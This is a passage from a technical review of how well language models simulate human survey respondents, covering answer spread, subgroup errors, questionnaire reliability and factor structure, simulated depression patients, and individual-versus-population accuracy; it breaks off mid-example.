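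Jang and colleagues link the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published every stage, the average total variation from the requested shares was 0.24 before this training. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after preference training and to 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The formula for reward training cannot explain the first increase, because that stage used no reward. The first increase possibly occurred because example answers usually show one good reply to each request, not the range of replies that people would give.

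Stated percentages have a different weakness, which is that the survey's results may have been in the model's training data. This is possible with OpinionQA because Pew publishes its data. Bang and colleagues found signs of this when they asked 16 models to state the shares for 961 questions from seven survey programmes. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the much-cited General Social Survey in the United States, but only between 13 and 79 on the other six programmes.

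They therefore also collected 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after all the models had finished training. On these, the models were as accurate as a sample of 7 to 49 respondents, compared with 6 to 23 on the older surveys. The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, so the higher figures don't rule out that memory helped on the older surveys. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, 23 respondents give a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and 49 give about 7.

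Some simple guesses come close to the weaker models or beat them. Giving every option an equal share is worth 4 respondents on the older surveys. Using another population's real answer to the same question is worth 10, which beats all five open models (7 to 27 billion parameters). Bang and colleagues also simulated a panel of 16 personas, but this did not consistently beat asking the model for the shares.

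The errors behind these averages were very uneven. The best model did better than its average worth on three quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. A pollster couldn't find those questions by comparing its predictions with a second model's, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

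A model's worth in respondents also measures how much it can add to a real poll. If the pollster weights the two correctly, 100 interviews plus a model worth 23 respondents give an estimate as accurate as 123 interviews. In a poll of 1,000 people, the same model would increase the effective sample size by about 2%.

### Spread in personality tests and economic games

Too little variety is also a problem outside opinion polls. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks including people's choices in economic games and their answers to a 50-question personality questionnaire. On nine tasks, it compared the models' answers with the spread of people's answers. In one of these tasks, a model read a person's demographic details and one question from the questionnaire, then predicted the person's answer.

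The table shows the seven models that ranked in the top five for predicting individuals or for matching the population. The first two columns are averages over all nine tasks, and the third covers only the questionnaire task just described. The second column gives the error in the mean, divided by the standard deviation among people.

| | Standard deviation, model/people | Error in the mean | Wasserstein distance, questionnaire |
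|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

People's own answers, resampled at random, would have a Wasserstein distance of about 0.26 on the questionnaire task, so a model can't realistically be expected to get below that. The six general-purpose models all had distances nearly three times as large or larger. Claude Opus 5 came closest to people's averages, but its answers varied the least. Its standard deviation ratio of 0.53 corresponds to a variance ratio of roughly 0.28, which is better than the 0.17 in the five-point example but still far below 1.

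Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, is the exception, with nearly the full human spread. But its predictions for individual people were much worse, ranking 18th of 20. A model can do well on spread and badly on individuals because age and country are weak predictors of personality. The safest guess for each person is therefore usually close to the average, and a set of such guesses has too little spread.

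Training on human behaviour does not always restore the spread of answers. Another model, OSim-8B, was trained on conversations and role-play and scored 0.90 on the questionnaire, no better than most general-purpose models. The Socrates models were trained on social-science surveys. At 8 billion parameters, the version trained directly on people's answers scored 0.55, while the version with preference training scored 0.93. At 14 billion parameters, the scores were 0.69 and 1.01. This is consistent with preference training concentrating a model's answers, although the preference-trained versions did better on some of the games.

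### The Pew Research Center's synthetic polls

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), which tested whether AI-generated survey data can reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. It used "digital twins", simulated respondents that answer according to a person's profile. It examined topical questions, expressions of certainty and factual knowledge separately, and checked how the results changed with the AI model.

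They concluded that the synthetic polls estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review from November 2026, reports the average error for what is apparently the same test. Over nearly 300 questions from three recent American Trends Panel questionnaires, the estimated share for an answer was off by an average of roughly 12 percentage points. A poll of about 11 randomly chosen people would have a similar average error on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The 12-point error is within the range that Bang and colleagues found for stated percentages, although the two tests used different questions and methods.

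An average of 12 points can result from very different mistakes. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the report, Smith and colleagues describe two recurring ones. The synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look nearly universal.

The lack of variety within each persona could produce both mistakes. Imagine a population with two groups of equal size, and a model that always gives the answer most common in the persona's group. The table shows the percentage who agree with each of two statements:

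| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A, people | 65% | 35% | 50% | 30 points |
| Statement A, model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Statement B, people | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| Statement B, model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The groups lean in different directions on statement A, and the model turns their moderate difference into a total split. They lean the same way on statement B, so the model erases their difference and makes everyone seem to agree. Real models are not quite this rigid, but the closer they come to this behavior, the more they will make both errors.

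### Right for everyone together, wrong for each group

The model's overall share on statement A is exactly right, at 50%, even though it is 35 points out for both groups. The overall share is the average of the group shares, weighted by each group's size:

overall error = Σ (group's share of the population × error for that group)

Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel, and errors for small groups have little effect on the overall result. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the model is off by 30 points for that group, the overall result moves by only 1.5 points. A pollster who checks a synthetic poll only against national figures could easily miss these errors.

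Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier study in which the company's synthetic samples came within four percentage points of the human results on frequently asked political questions. The errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Part of the error in the smallest groups may also come from sampling error in the human survey. If a survey includes only 30 people from a group, its estimate for an evenly split question has a standard error of about 9 points.

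The November review describes another 2026 study that found the same pattern. Models predicted the overall shares in several Pew surveys better than simple baselines, including the historical average, but got partisan differences wrong.

### When the survey average does better

To be useful, a model's estimates of how groups answer should at least be more accurate than estimates that ignore the groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested this in December 2026 with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and Ratto compared their answers with those the groups had given in the surveys.

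The models lost to the simplest possible alternative. Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' group-specific answers.

The two statements in the table show how this can happen. On statement A, the average of 50% is off by 15 points for each group, and the model is off by 35. On statement B, the average of 70% is off by 10 points for each group, and the model is off by 20 for one and 40 for the other. Using the average for every group ignores the differences between them, but the resulting errors are small when the groups differ little. The comparison favours the average in one respect, because the average comes from the survey that the models had to predict, and a pollster who hasn't run the survey doesn't have that figure.

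Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Depending on the topic, they understated or overstated differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. The three models' answers also differed, and sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Ratto warns of significant harm if organisations use such answers to design policy or to advise people about health or jobs.

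Bang and colleagues got a better result for the best models. They took 246 questions, with results for twenty subgroups of Americans, from five weekly polls by The Economist and YouGov. The overall result estimated a subgroup's answers as accurately as a sample of 15 people from that subgroup would, while the strongest model matched a sample of 27. On an evenly split question, samples of those sizes have typical errors of about 13 and 10 points.

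The choice of groups probably explains part of the disagreement. Bang and colleagues included groups by party, ideology and 2024 vote. These groups often differ sharply on political questions, so the overall result predicts their answers poorly. Ratto's groups were all demographic or economic, and most of the topics were less partisan. The methods also differed, with Ratto using persona prompting and Bang and colleagues asking for percentages.

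Researchers also disagree about which group differences models get wrong. Smith and colleagues found that models exaggerated differences, but *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike than they are. Its models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. Ratto found nearly the opposite on some questions. The models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. A pollster therefore can't correct the bias by shrinking or stretching every difference by the same factor.

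Bang and colleagues improved the models' estimates most by putting the actual overall poll result in the prompt. The strongest model's estimates for a subgroup had been as accurate as a survey of 27 respondents, and with the overall result they were as accurate as a survey of 163. On an evenly split question, that cuts the typical error from about 10 percentage points to 4. The model's estimates of how these groups differ from the country as a whole must therefore have been fairly good, and much of its earlier error must have come from its estimate of the national result. A pollster who uses this method still has to survey the public first.

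## How answers hang together across questions

A model could match the answer shares on every question, for the whole country and for every subgroup, and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Imagine two populations that take a test of two items. In both, half the people pass each item. In population 1 the same half passes both items, while in population 2 passing one item has no bearing on passing the other:

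| | Both right | Only item 1 right | Only item 2 right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Population 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Both populations have the same pass rates, but only population 1 gives reason to believe that the items measure a common trait, such as mathematical ability. A teacher could predict every pupil's result on item 2 from item 1 in population 1, but could do no better than chance in population 2. Repeatedly asking one model the same questions in fresh prompts produces a population like population 2.

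### Reliability, factors and invariance

Latent structure is the pattern of correlations between items that suggests they measure a common trait. Cronbach's alpha, the classical measure of a questionnaire's reliability, reduces it to one number:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. Each item in the example has a variance of 0.25. In population 1 the total score is 0 or 2, with a variance of 1, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 0.5/1) = 1. In population 2 the total has a variance of only 0.5, and alpha is 0. When alpha is low, a person's total score is mostly noise, and ranking people by it means little.

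A high alpha doesn't prove that all the items measure one trait, because alpha also rises with the number of items. Ten equally variable items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81, and forty items with an average correlation of only 0.1 have an alpha of 0.82. Factor analysis therefore looks at which items go together. It describes each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + remainder

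The loading is how strongly answers to the item depend on the trait, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero on the chosen scale. A questionnaire can measure several traits, or factors. For example, a well-known work engagement questionnaire has separate factors for vigour, dedication and absorption. If simulated respondents' answers merged the three, a researcher would wrongly conclude that employees don't distinguish them.

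Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings of the same items in two groups:

congruence = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

where a is an item's loading in one group and b its loading in the other. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 is a fair match and 0.95 or more means that the factors are the same. But the coefficient doesn't subtract the averages as Pearson's correlation does, so it can be high by chance. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for people and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 for models, the congruence is 0.65, although Pearson's correlation is −0.93.

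Measurement invariance is the stricter requirement that a questionnaire works the same way in both groups. To test it, researchers fit one factor model to the two groups together and force more and more of its parameters to be equal across them, stopping when the fit gets clearly worse.

| Step | What must be equal | What failure means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The questionnaire measures different things in the two groups |
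| Metric | The loadings | A one-point difference in the trait affects answers differently, so variances and relationships between traits are not comparable |
| Scalar | The intercepts | A difference in average scores may come from the items and not from the trait |

Failing the scalar step is the questionnaire equivalent of differential item functioning. If an item's intercept is 3 for people and 3.5 for simulated respondents, the simulated respondents answer half a point higher on average at the same level of the trait. A fourth step, residual invariance, also requires the part of each answer that the trait doesn't explain to vary equally in both groups, which matters when comparing raw scores.

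### An audit with Lithuanian employees

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) checked how much of this structure 37 language models reproduce. The human data came from 263 employees of Lithuanian businesses, who answered 68 items in spring 2020 on their work performance, attitudes to change, engagement with work and engagement with change at work. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees, which included their age, education, role and sector, and completed the whole questionnaire in Lithuanian as each of them.

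The audit covers six properties, five of which make up a similarity score between 0 and 1:

- Answer shares (weight 0.25) measures how close the shares are on each item.
- Item correlations (0.25) is the correlation between the people's table of item correlations and the model's.
- Reliability (0.20) is 1 minus the gap in alpha on the attitudes questionnaire.
- Indirect effect (0.20) concerns a chain of three traits. Employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged (a standardised coefficient of 0.42), and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher (0.39). The product, 0.16, is the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. The component falls from 1 to 0 as the model's figure moves 0.5 away from this.
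- Group differences (0.10) measures whether gaps between groups, such as managers and other staff, have the right direction and roughly the right size.

The sixth property, factor structure, stays outside the score.

To show what a given score is worth, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated it for several alternatives that use no language model. The most important is a Gaussian copula, a statistical generator that takes the answer shares and item correlations from real data and draws random respondents who reproduce both. Fitted to all 263 employees, it scored 0.94, but that version had already used the answers it was to match. A fairer version used only the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate. For a ceiling, the real answers of the 100 simulated employees went through the same scoring. (A different ceiling, from a held-out fifth of the sample, was 0.83, but with only 53 people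 it is noisier.)

| | Score | Answer shares | Item correlations | Reliability | Indirect effect | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula fitted to 163 other people | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax M3 (best model) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (among the lowest) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
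| Each item drawn separately | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The last row shows population 2 at full scale. Drawing each item separately from the real answer shares reproduces those shares almost perfectly but loses nearly all of the correlations between items.

The best model matches the copula and scores 0.07 below the real answers. This is a poor result for a researcher who already has survey data, since a copula costs less to run and is about as good. The result matters less to a researcher who has no data, because the copula can't produce anything without people's answers to the same questionnaire.

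The models did worse on a second test, in which classifiers learned to tell simulated respondents from people. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it rates a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random person, and guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC for the 37 models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97, but the classifiers could not distinguish people from respondents generated by the copula fitted to all the employees.

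The way the models used the answer scale probably made many of them distinguishable from people. People chose one of the ends in 27% of their answers, while the models did so in about 5% and chose the midpoint far more often. Answers within one person's questionnaire had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a simulated respondent.

The factor structure results depended on the questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels 500 times to estimate the congruence expected by chance. For work performance, average congruence was 0.83, compared with 0.37 by chance, and all 30 models with a usable factor solution had higher congruence than the shuffled versions. For work engagement, average congruence was 0.86, but the chance level was 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than shuffling. Judged by the conventional thresholds alone, engagement would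 have looked like the better match.

### Why over-coherent answers flatter a questionnaire

The models' answers were too consistent across questions. Alpha was higher for simulated respondents than for people in 79% of the comparisons, by a median of 0.05. On a six-item scale, an increase from 0.80 to 0.85 means the average correlation between items rises from 0.40 to 0.49. To get the same increase with real respondents, a developer would have to add two or three items of the same quality.

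Suppose one draft item is ambiguous. Half the employees read it one way and half the other, so it correlates weakly with the rest, and a trial on people would flag it. A model that answers from a general impression of a hardworking employee may answer this item in line with the others. If so, a trial on the model gives the draft a higher alpha than human answers would, and the faulty item stays in. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls reliability "empty" when there is no evidence that a test measures what it is meant to.

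The same over-coherence blurs distinctions between traits. A common check divides the average correlation between items from two subscales by the average correlation between items within the same subscale. A ratio above 0.85 suggests that the subscales are not distinct. A third of the pairs of subscales failed this check among people, compared with two thirds among simulated respondents.

Alpha is inflated because the models' answers lose variation specific to single items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the inflation to narrow use of the scale, but that can't be the whole explanation. If every answer moved halfway towards the midpoint, all the variances in the formula would shrink by the same factor and alpha would stay the same. In the audit, the profiles included a rating of how relevant the changes at work were to the employee. The correlation between this rating and the answer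 to "I don't like changes" was only −0.14 among people, but averaged −0.72 for the models. The models' answers followed this one detail of the profile as if it were an attitude, and when one detail drives many answers, those answers correlate with each other.

Relationships between traits were too strong as well. The median indirect effect was 0.42 among simulated respondents and 0.16 among people, so a researcher who planned a study around the simulated figure would recruit too few participants. The human data showed no clear indirect effect for seven other chains of traits, but the models' pooled answers showed one for four of them. In one of those four, from task performance through attitudes to counterproductive behaviour, the effect was −0.02 among people and −0.11 among simulated respondents. Pooling exaggerates the problem somewhat because it compares more than 3,600 simulated respondents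 with 263 people, and a small real effect could go undetected in the smaller group. When the models were analysed separately, the typical model produced false effects for two of the seven chains.

A practical test gave similar results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each model's simulated respondents to fit a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then applied it to real employees. A formula fitted to people explained 28% of the variance in performance. The formulas fitted to simulated data were on average worse than predicting the same value for everyone. Four models matched the human figure, but MiniMax M3, which ranked first on the similarity score, did not.

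The consistency of simulated respondents over time doesn't help either. When the models answered repeatedly from the same profiles, their scores were more stable than people's usually are (a median of 0.87 against a published 0.78). But switching the questionnaire to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, five times as much as a repeat run did. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes this combination as typical of language models, which are rigid under fixed conditions and too sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

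### How much depends on the weights

Nothing in test theory says that item correlations deserve a weight of 0.25 and group differences 0.10, so one can object that the ranking is arbitrary. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed the weights before collecting any model answers, which rules out choosing them to suit the result but doesn't make them right. They also recalculated the scores with other weights:

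| Weights | Best model | Copula fitted to other people | Copula fitted to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| All five equal | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Only correlations and reliability | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| More on indirect effect and group differences | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The copula fitted to everyone scores best each time, but it had the advantage of being fitted to the answers themselves. Whether the best model only ties with the fairer copula depends on the weights. With the last set, the model is clearly ahead of that copula and almost matches the real answers (0.80).

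The indirect-effect component is a bigger weakness than the weights. Drawing each item separately destroys every relationship between traits but still scores 0.67 on this component, because an effect of zero is only 0.16 away from the human value. The real answers of the 100 employees score only 0.71, since the effect is hard to estimate from so few people. MiniMax M3 scores a perfect 1.00, higher than the real answers, but with 37 models in the comparison, some were likely to come close to the human value by luck. If MiniMax M3 had scored 0.71 on this component, its total would be 0.76. It ranks 22nd on answer shares, correlations and reliability alone.

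Reliability makes up a fifth of the total score but hardly distinguishes the models, which all scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on it. The individual components are more informative than the total. On item correlations, the best of the 37 models reached 0.81, level with the copula fitted to other people's answers, and the median model reached 0.74. All these figures come from one mostly female sample in one country, surveyed during its first pandemic lockdown.

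### Developing questionnaires on simulated answers

A model might reproduce which items belong together even if it gets the strength of the correlations wrong. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. Each of their four studies had about 300 British people and as many simulated respondents described by age, gender and usually ethnicity. Two of the studies used an existing questionnaire. In the other two, they used simulated answers to choose the items and factors of a new questionnaire before giving it to people.

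| Questionnaire | Developed on | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | People | No | No | No |
| Confidence with digital technology | People | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | Simulated answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety about AI | Simulated answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main criterion was the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should fall by no more than 0.010 at each step. For digital technology, it fell by 0.016 at the metric step and 0.031 at the scalar step. For shame and guilt, it fell by 0.011 at the scalar step, just over the limit, so that questionnaire passed the step only approximately. No questionnaire passed the residual step.

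The new questionnaires unexpectedly did better than the existing ones. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a model's answers reflect a standard reading of the items, free of the peculiarities of a particular sample, so factors found in those answers carry over to people. Selection may also have helped, because the developers kept the items that grouped clearly in the simulated answers, and items that group clearly by meaning are likely to do so for people too. A questionnaire developed on people can contain groupings that depend on experience rather than wording, and these are less likely to appear in a model's answers.

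The two groups can pass the scalar step and still have different scores, because invariance concerns how the items relate to a trait, not how much of the trait each group has. The shapes of the score distributions differed in all four studies, and so did the variances, on every subscale. Part of the difference in variance comes from averaging each simulated answer over three prompts, which reduces variation.

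Cipriani and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about their simulated respondents, which are repeated draws from a single model. Treating the randomness of those draws as differences between people may be a category mistake. Factors can appear in such data because the model writes all its answers in one reply and can make its answers to similar statements consistent. The factors would then reflect how similar the items are in meaning, which helps with sorting draft items but is not evidence of how people differ. Cipriani and colleagues therefore recommend using simulated data only for early drafts.

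### Simulated patients and real depression scores

Trainee therapists practise on simulated patients, and developers use them to test chatbots that assess mental health. For both purposes, the simulated patients need to differ from one another as real patients do. On the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). NHANES, a US national health survey, has tens of thousands of completed PHQ-9 forms with which to compare simulated patients' answers.

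*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) had four low-cost models fill in an eight-item version of a depression questionnaire 28,800 times, as members of 120 demographic groups. Individual forms looked credible. A high total should come with a score of at least 2 for low mood or loss of interest, and only 2.7% of the high-scoring forms broke this rule, compared with the 10.4% expected if each item's answers were shuffled between forms in a way that accounted for their totals. But in every group with national data, the models' average total was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale. The national data came from NHANES, which interviewed most participants in person, and this may lower their scores. A newer wave without interviewers narrowed the gaps by about a point but closed none of them.

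Subtracting the excess from each group's scores would correct the averages, but the correlations between symptoms also differed between simulated groups. These differences were small between racial groups and larger between income groups and between transgender and cisgender personas, and all were larger than random relabelling would produce. A standard factor model also fitted every simulated group less well than its real counterpart. Because these correlations come from repeated answers to a limited set of descriptions, not from thousands of distinct patients, Keough makes no claim about whether the models' overall variance is too small.

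*The Average Patient* (2026) does address variance, by comparing people and simulated patients with the same total score. Two people with a total of 9 may share no symptoms. One might score 3 each for poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration, and the other 3 each for low mood, loss of interest and worthlessness, with 0 for every other symptom. The differences between their item scores add up to 18. Two simulated patients who score 1 on every symptom also have a total of 9, but the differences between their item scores add up to 0.

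The 17 models in *The Average Patient* came close to this pattern. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, two real forms differed 3 to 9 times as much as two forms from the same model. Nearly all simulated patients had all of the first eight symptoms, while about half of the real respondents did. On a trauma questionnaire, people whom researchers had told to fake the effects of an injury answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as genuine patients with the same totals, while no model playing a genuine patient had a ratio above 0.37.

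The correlations between symptoms were also less realistic. With the total held fixed, the correlations in separate samples of real people agreed with the national pattern at 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. The models' correlations agreed with it at 0.13 to 0.61. Adding random noise until the simulated patients varied as much as real ones lowered the agreement to 0.01 to 0.12, because noise pushes the answers towards population 2. An IRT model with a single trait, fitted to real forms, generated patients who varied as much as real ones, and a simple classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart. The correlations between these patients' symptoms still agreed with the national pattern at only 0.40, because one trait cannot explain why physical symptoms such as tiredness and poor sleep tend to occur together.

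Giving the model a real person's symptom profile, so that it only had to put the symptoms into words, restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. This matters for testing an assessment chatbot, because simulated patients told only how severe their depression is report almost every symptom. A chatbot that marks every symptom as present then looks as good as one that relies on the patient's answers. With real profiles, the chatbot in *The Average Patient* identified 96% to 98% of the symptoms correctly, while marking every symptom as present would have scored 81%. Researchers have also tried to restore the structure of human answers by training a model to answer from trait scores.

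## Matching each person or matching the population

When a simulated respondent represents a real person, researchers can compare its answers with that person's answers as well as with the population's. The model that best matches individuals may not be the one that best matches the population.

Suppose that each of 100 people has a 70% chance of saying yes to a question, and a model has to predict each person's answer. If it always predicts yes, it will be correct for 70 people on average, but everyone in its simulated population will say yes. If it draws each answer at random with a 70% chance of yes, its share of yes answers will be close to the real population's. But a prediction is then correct only when the model and the person both say yes (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or both say no (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), so the model will be correct for 58 people on average.

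A compromise doesn't escape the problem. If the model says yes with probability q, its accuracy is

0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

which is highest when q is 1. Every ten points by which the model moves from 100% towards the true share cost it four points of accuracy.

The two goals conflict only because a response matrix needs a definite answer for each person. If the model could instead reply "70% yes" for each of 100 people, the forecasts would add up to 70 expected yes answers, and no other forecast would be better for any one person.

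### Variation among people and uncertainty within one person

A 70% share can come from people who are all unsure or from people who have made up their minds and disagree. Here are three populations that would look the same in a single survey:

| Each person's chance of saying yes | Share saying yes | Same answer if asked twice | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 70% | 58% | 70% |
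| 100% for half, 40% for the other half | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| 100% for 70 people, 0% for 30 | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the accuracy of a predictor that is given each person's chance of giving each answer and always picks the likelier one. A predictor given only the overall share has the same 70/58 choice in all three populations. More information about each person would improve its accuracy in the second and third populations but not in the first, where the overall share already equals each person's chance.

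To tell these populations apart, researchers have to ask the same people again. The variance of a yes-or-no answer with a 70% share is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it splits into two parts:

- The uncertainty within people is half the share who change their answer. In the second population, 24% do, so this part is 0.12.
- The variation among people is the remainder, here 0.09.

The calculation assumes that people answer afresh the second time. People who repeat their first answer from memory will look more certain than they are, and people whose opinions have changed in between will look less certain.

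A model can match the total variance in human answers but divide it wrongly within and between personas. Repeated answers to one persona prompt reflect only the model's uncertainty about that persona, and differences between personas reflect only what the descriptions contain. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a single process explains why synthetic respondents succeed with totals and fail with individuals.

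### The test-retest ceiling

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match every answer. For this reason, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, asked 1,052 Americans the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Before the first round, an AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours about their life and views. The researchers put the whole transcript in a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

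People who answered 177 General Social Survey questions twice gave the same answer both times in 81% of cases. The simulations matched people's first answers in 69% of cases. Dividing each simulation's accuracy by its person's consistency gave an average score of 0.85. Simulations given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so most of the score did not depend on the interview. With a random 80% of the interview transcript removed, the simulations still scored 0.79.

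The test-retest figure is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. A person's second answer is a random draw, and always predicting their more likely answer is at least as accurate as drawing again. In the first population above, people repeat their answer only 58% of the time, while a model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time, so its score would be 1.21. If all the survey questions had been yes-or-no and everyone equally consistent, 81% agreement would mean that each person gives their usual answer about 90% of the time. The simulations' 69% would then be 77% of the best possible accuracy, not 85%. The real questions had 3.7 options on average, so this calculation shows only the direction of the error.

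A model can also match individuals' answers well without capturing how people differ. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which uses data from people who repeated 17 experimental tasks, therefore reports two correlations. One is calculated across people on the same task, and the other across one person's answers to many items. A twin that gave everyone the population's average answers could do well on the second, because some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everyone, but it would fail the first because its answers would be the same for each person.

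### A better prompt for individuals, a worse one for the total

Changing the prompt can improve one kind of match and worsen the other. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement…*, had three models predict how 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey had answered two questions, one about whether vaccines are safe (on a five-point scale) and one about how much confidence they had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines (on a three-point scale). The models received each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party.

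The six prompts combined two styles with three positions for the person's party (first, middle or last). The conversational style used sentences and addressed the model as the respondent. The formal style listed the profile as labelled fields, like a survey record. Each model answered each prompt three times, and its most frequent answer counted as the prediction.

Huang and Lee measured agreement with individuals by weighted kappa:

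κ = 1 − (mean squared error / the error expected if predictions and answers were unrelated)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. The error expected by chance grows when the predictions are more spread out, so κ can rise while the predictions get worse. Suppose that people's answers have a variance of 1, and that the predictions have the right average and correlate with the answers at 0.4. Raising the variance of the predictions from 0.25 to 1 then increases the mean squared error from 0.85 to 1.2, but it also increases κ from 0.32 to 0.40.

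The table shows how results for the government question changed relative to the conversational prompt that puts party last. Distance is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answer shares, so a positive change means a worse match. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals where Huang and Lee report them in their main results.

| | Formal style: κ | Formal style: distance | Formal style, party first: κ | Formal style, party first: distance |
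|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.057 | −0.074 | +0.180 (0.102 to 0.262) | −0.129 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.078 (0.032 to 0.125) | +0.038 (0.003 to 0.076) | +0.134 (0.078 to 0.192) | −0.009 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.039 | −0.088 | +0.073 (0.013 to 0.134) | −0.065 |

The formal style raised Claude's agreement with individuals from 0.321 to 0.398, but it also increased Claude's distance from the real shares from 0.385 to 0.424. After correction for the number of comparisons, this increase in distance narrowly missed significance, but the average increase over the three party positions, 0.036 (0.008 to 0.066), was significant. The distance also increased with two other formal wordings, and when Huang and Lee used one randomly chosen answer per person instead of the most frequent one.

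This was the exception, since the distance clearly improved in 15 of the 24 comparisons across models, questions and prompt changes, and clearly worsened in only two, both for Claude on this question. A prompt that helps a model use its information about people can improve the match to each person and the match to the population at once, as better information would in the second and third populations above.

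The gain and the harm seem to have come from different parts of Claude's prompt. In a follow-up, listing the profile as fields raised κ by 0.063 and reduced the distance by 0.090. The formal wording had no clear effect on κ but increased the distance by 0.137, so a researcher who tested only agreement with individuals would have missed the harm and kept both changes.

The models also made errors that a trade-off does not explain. On the government question, a simple regression on the same six facts, tested on people it had not been fitted to, did better on both measures (a κ of 0.48 and a distance of 0.08) than the best model with the basic prompt, Gemini 3 Flash (0.43 and 0.18). On vaccine safety, Claude had the highest κ of the three models (0.32) but predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

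### Turning probabilities into answers

Decision models are a type of language model that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale and writes no text. They became available through a common service in September and October 2026. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 of them in *Probable but Not Valid*, using the 100 employee profiles and 68 items from their earlier Lithuanian audit.

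One profile described a 22-year-old woman in her first year of work. For the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time", a model called Jev 1.13 gave these probabilities:

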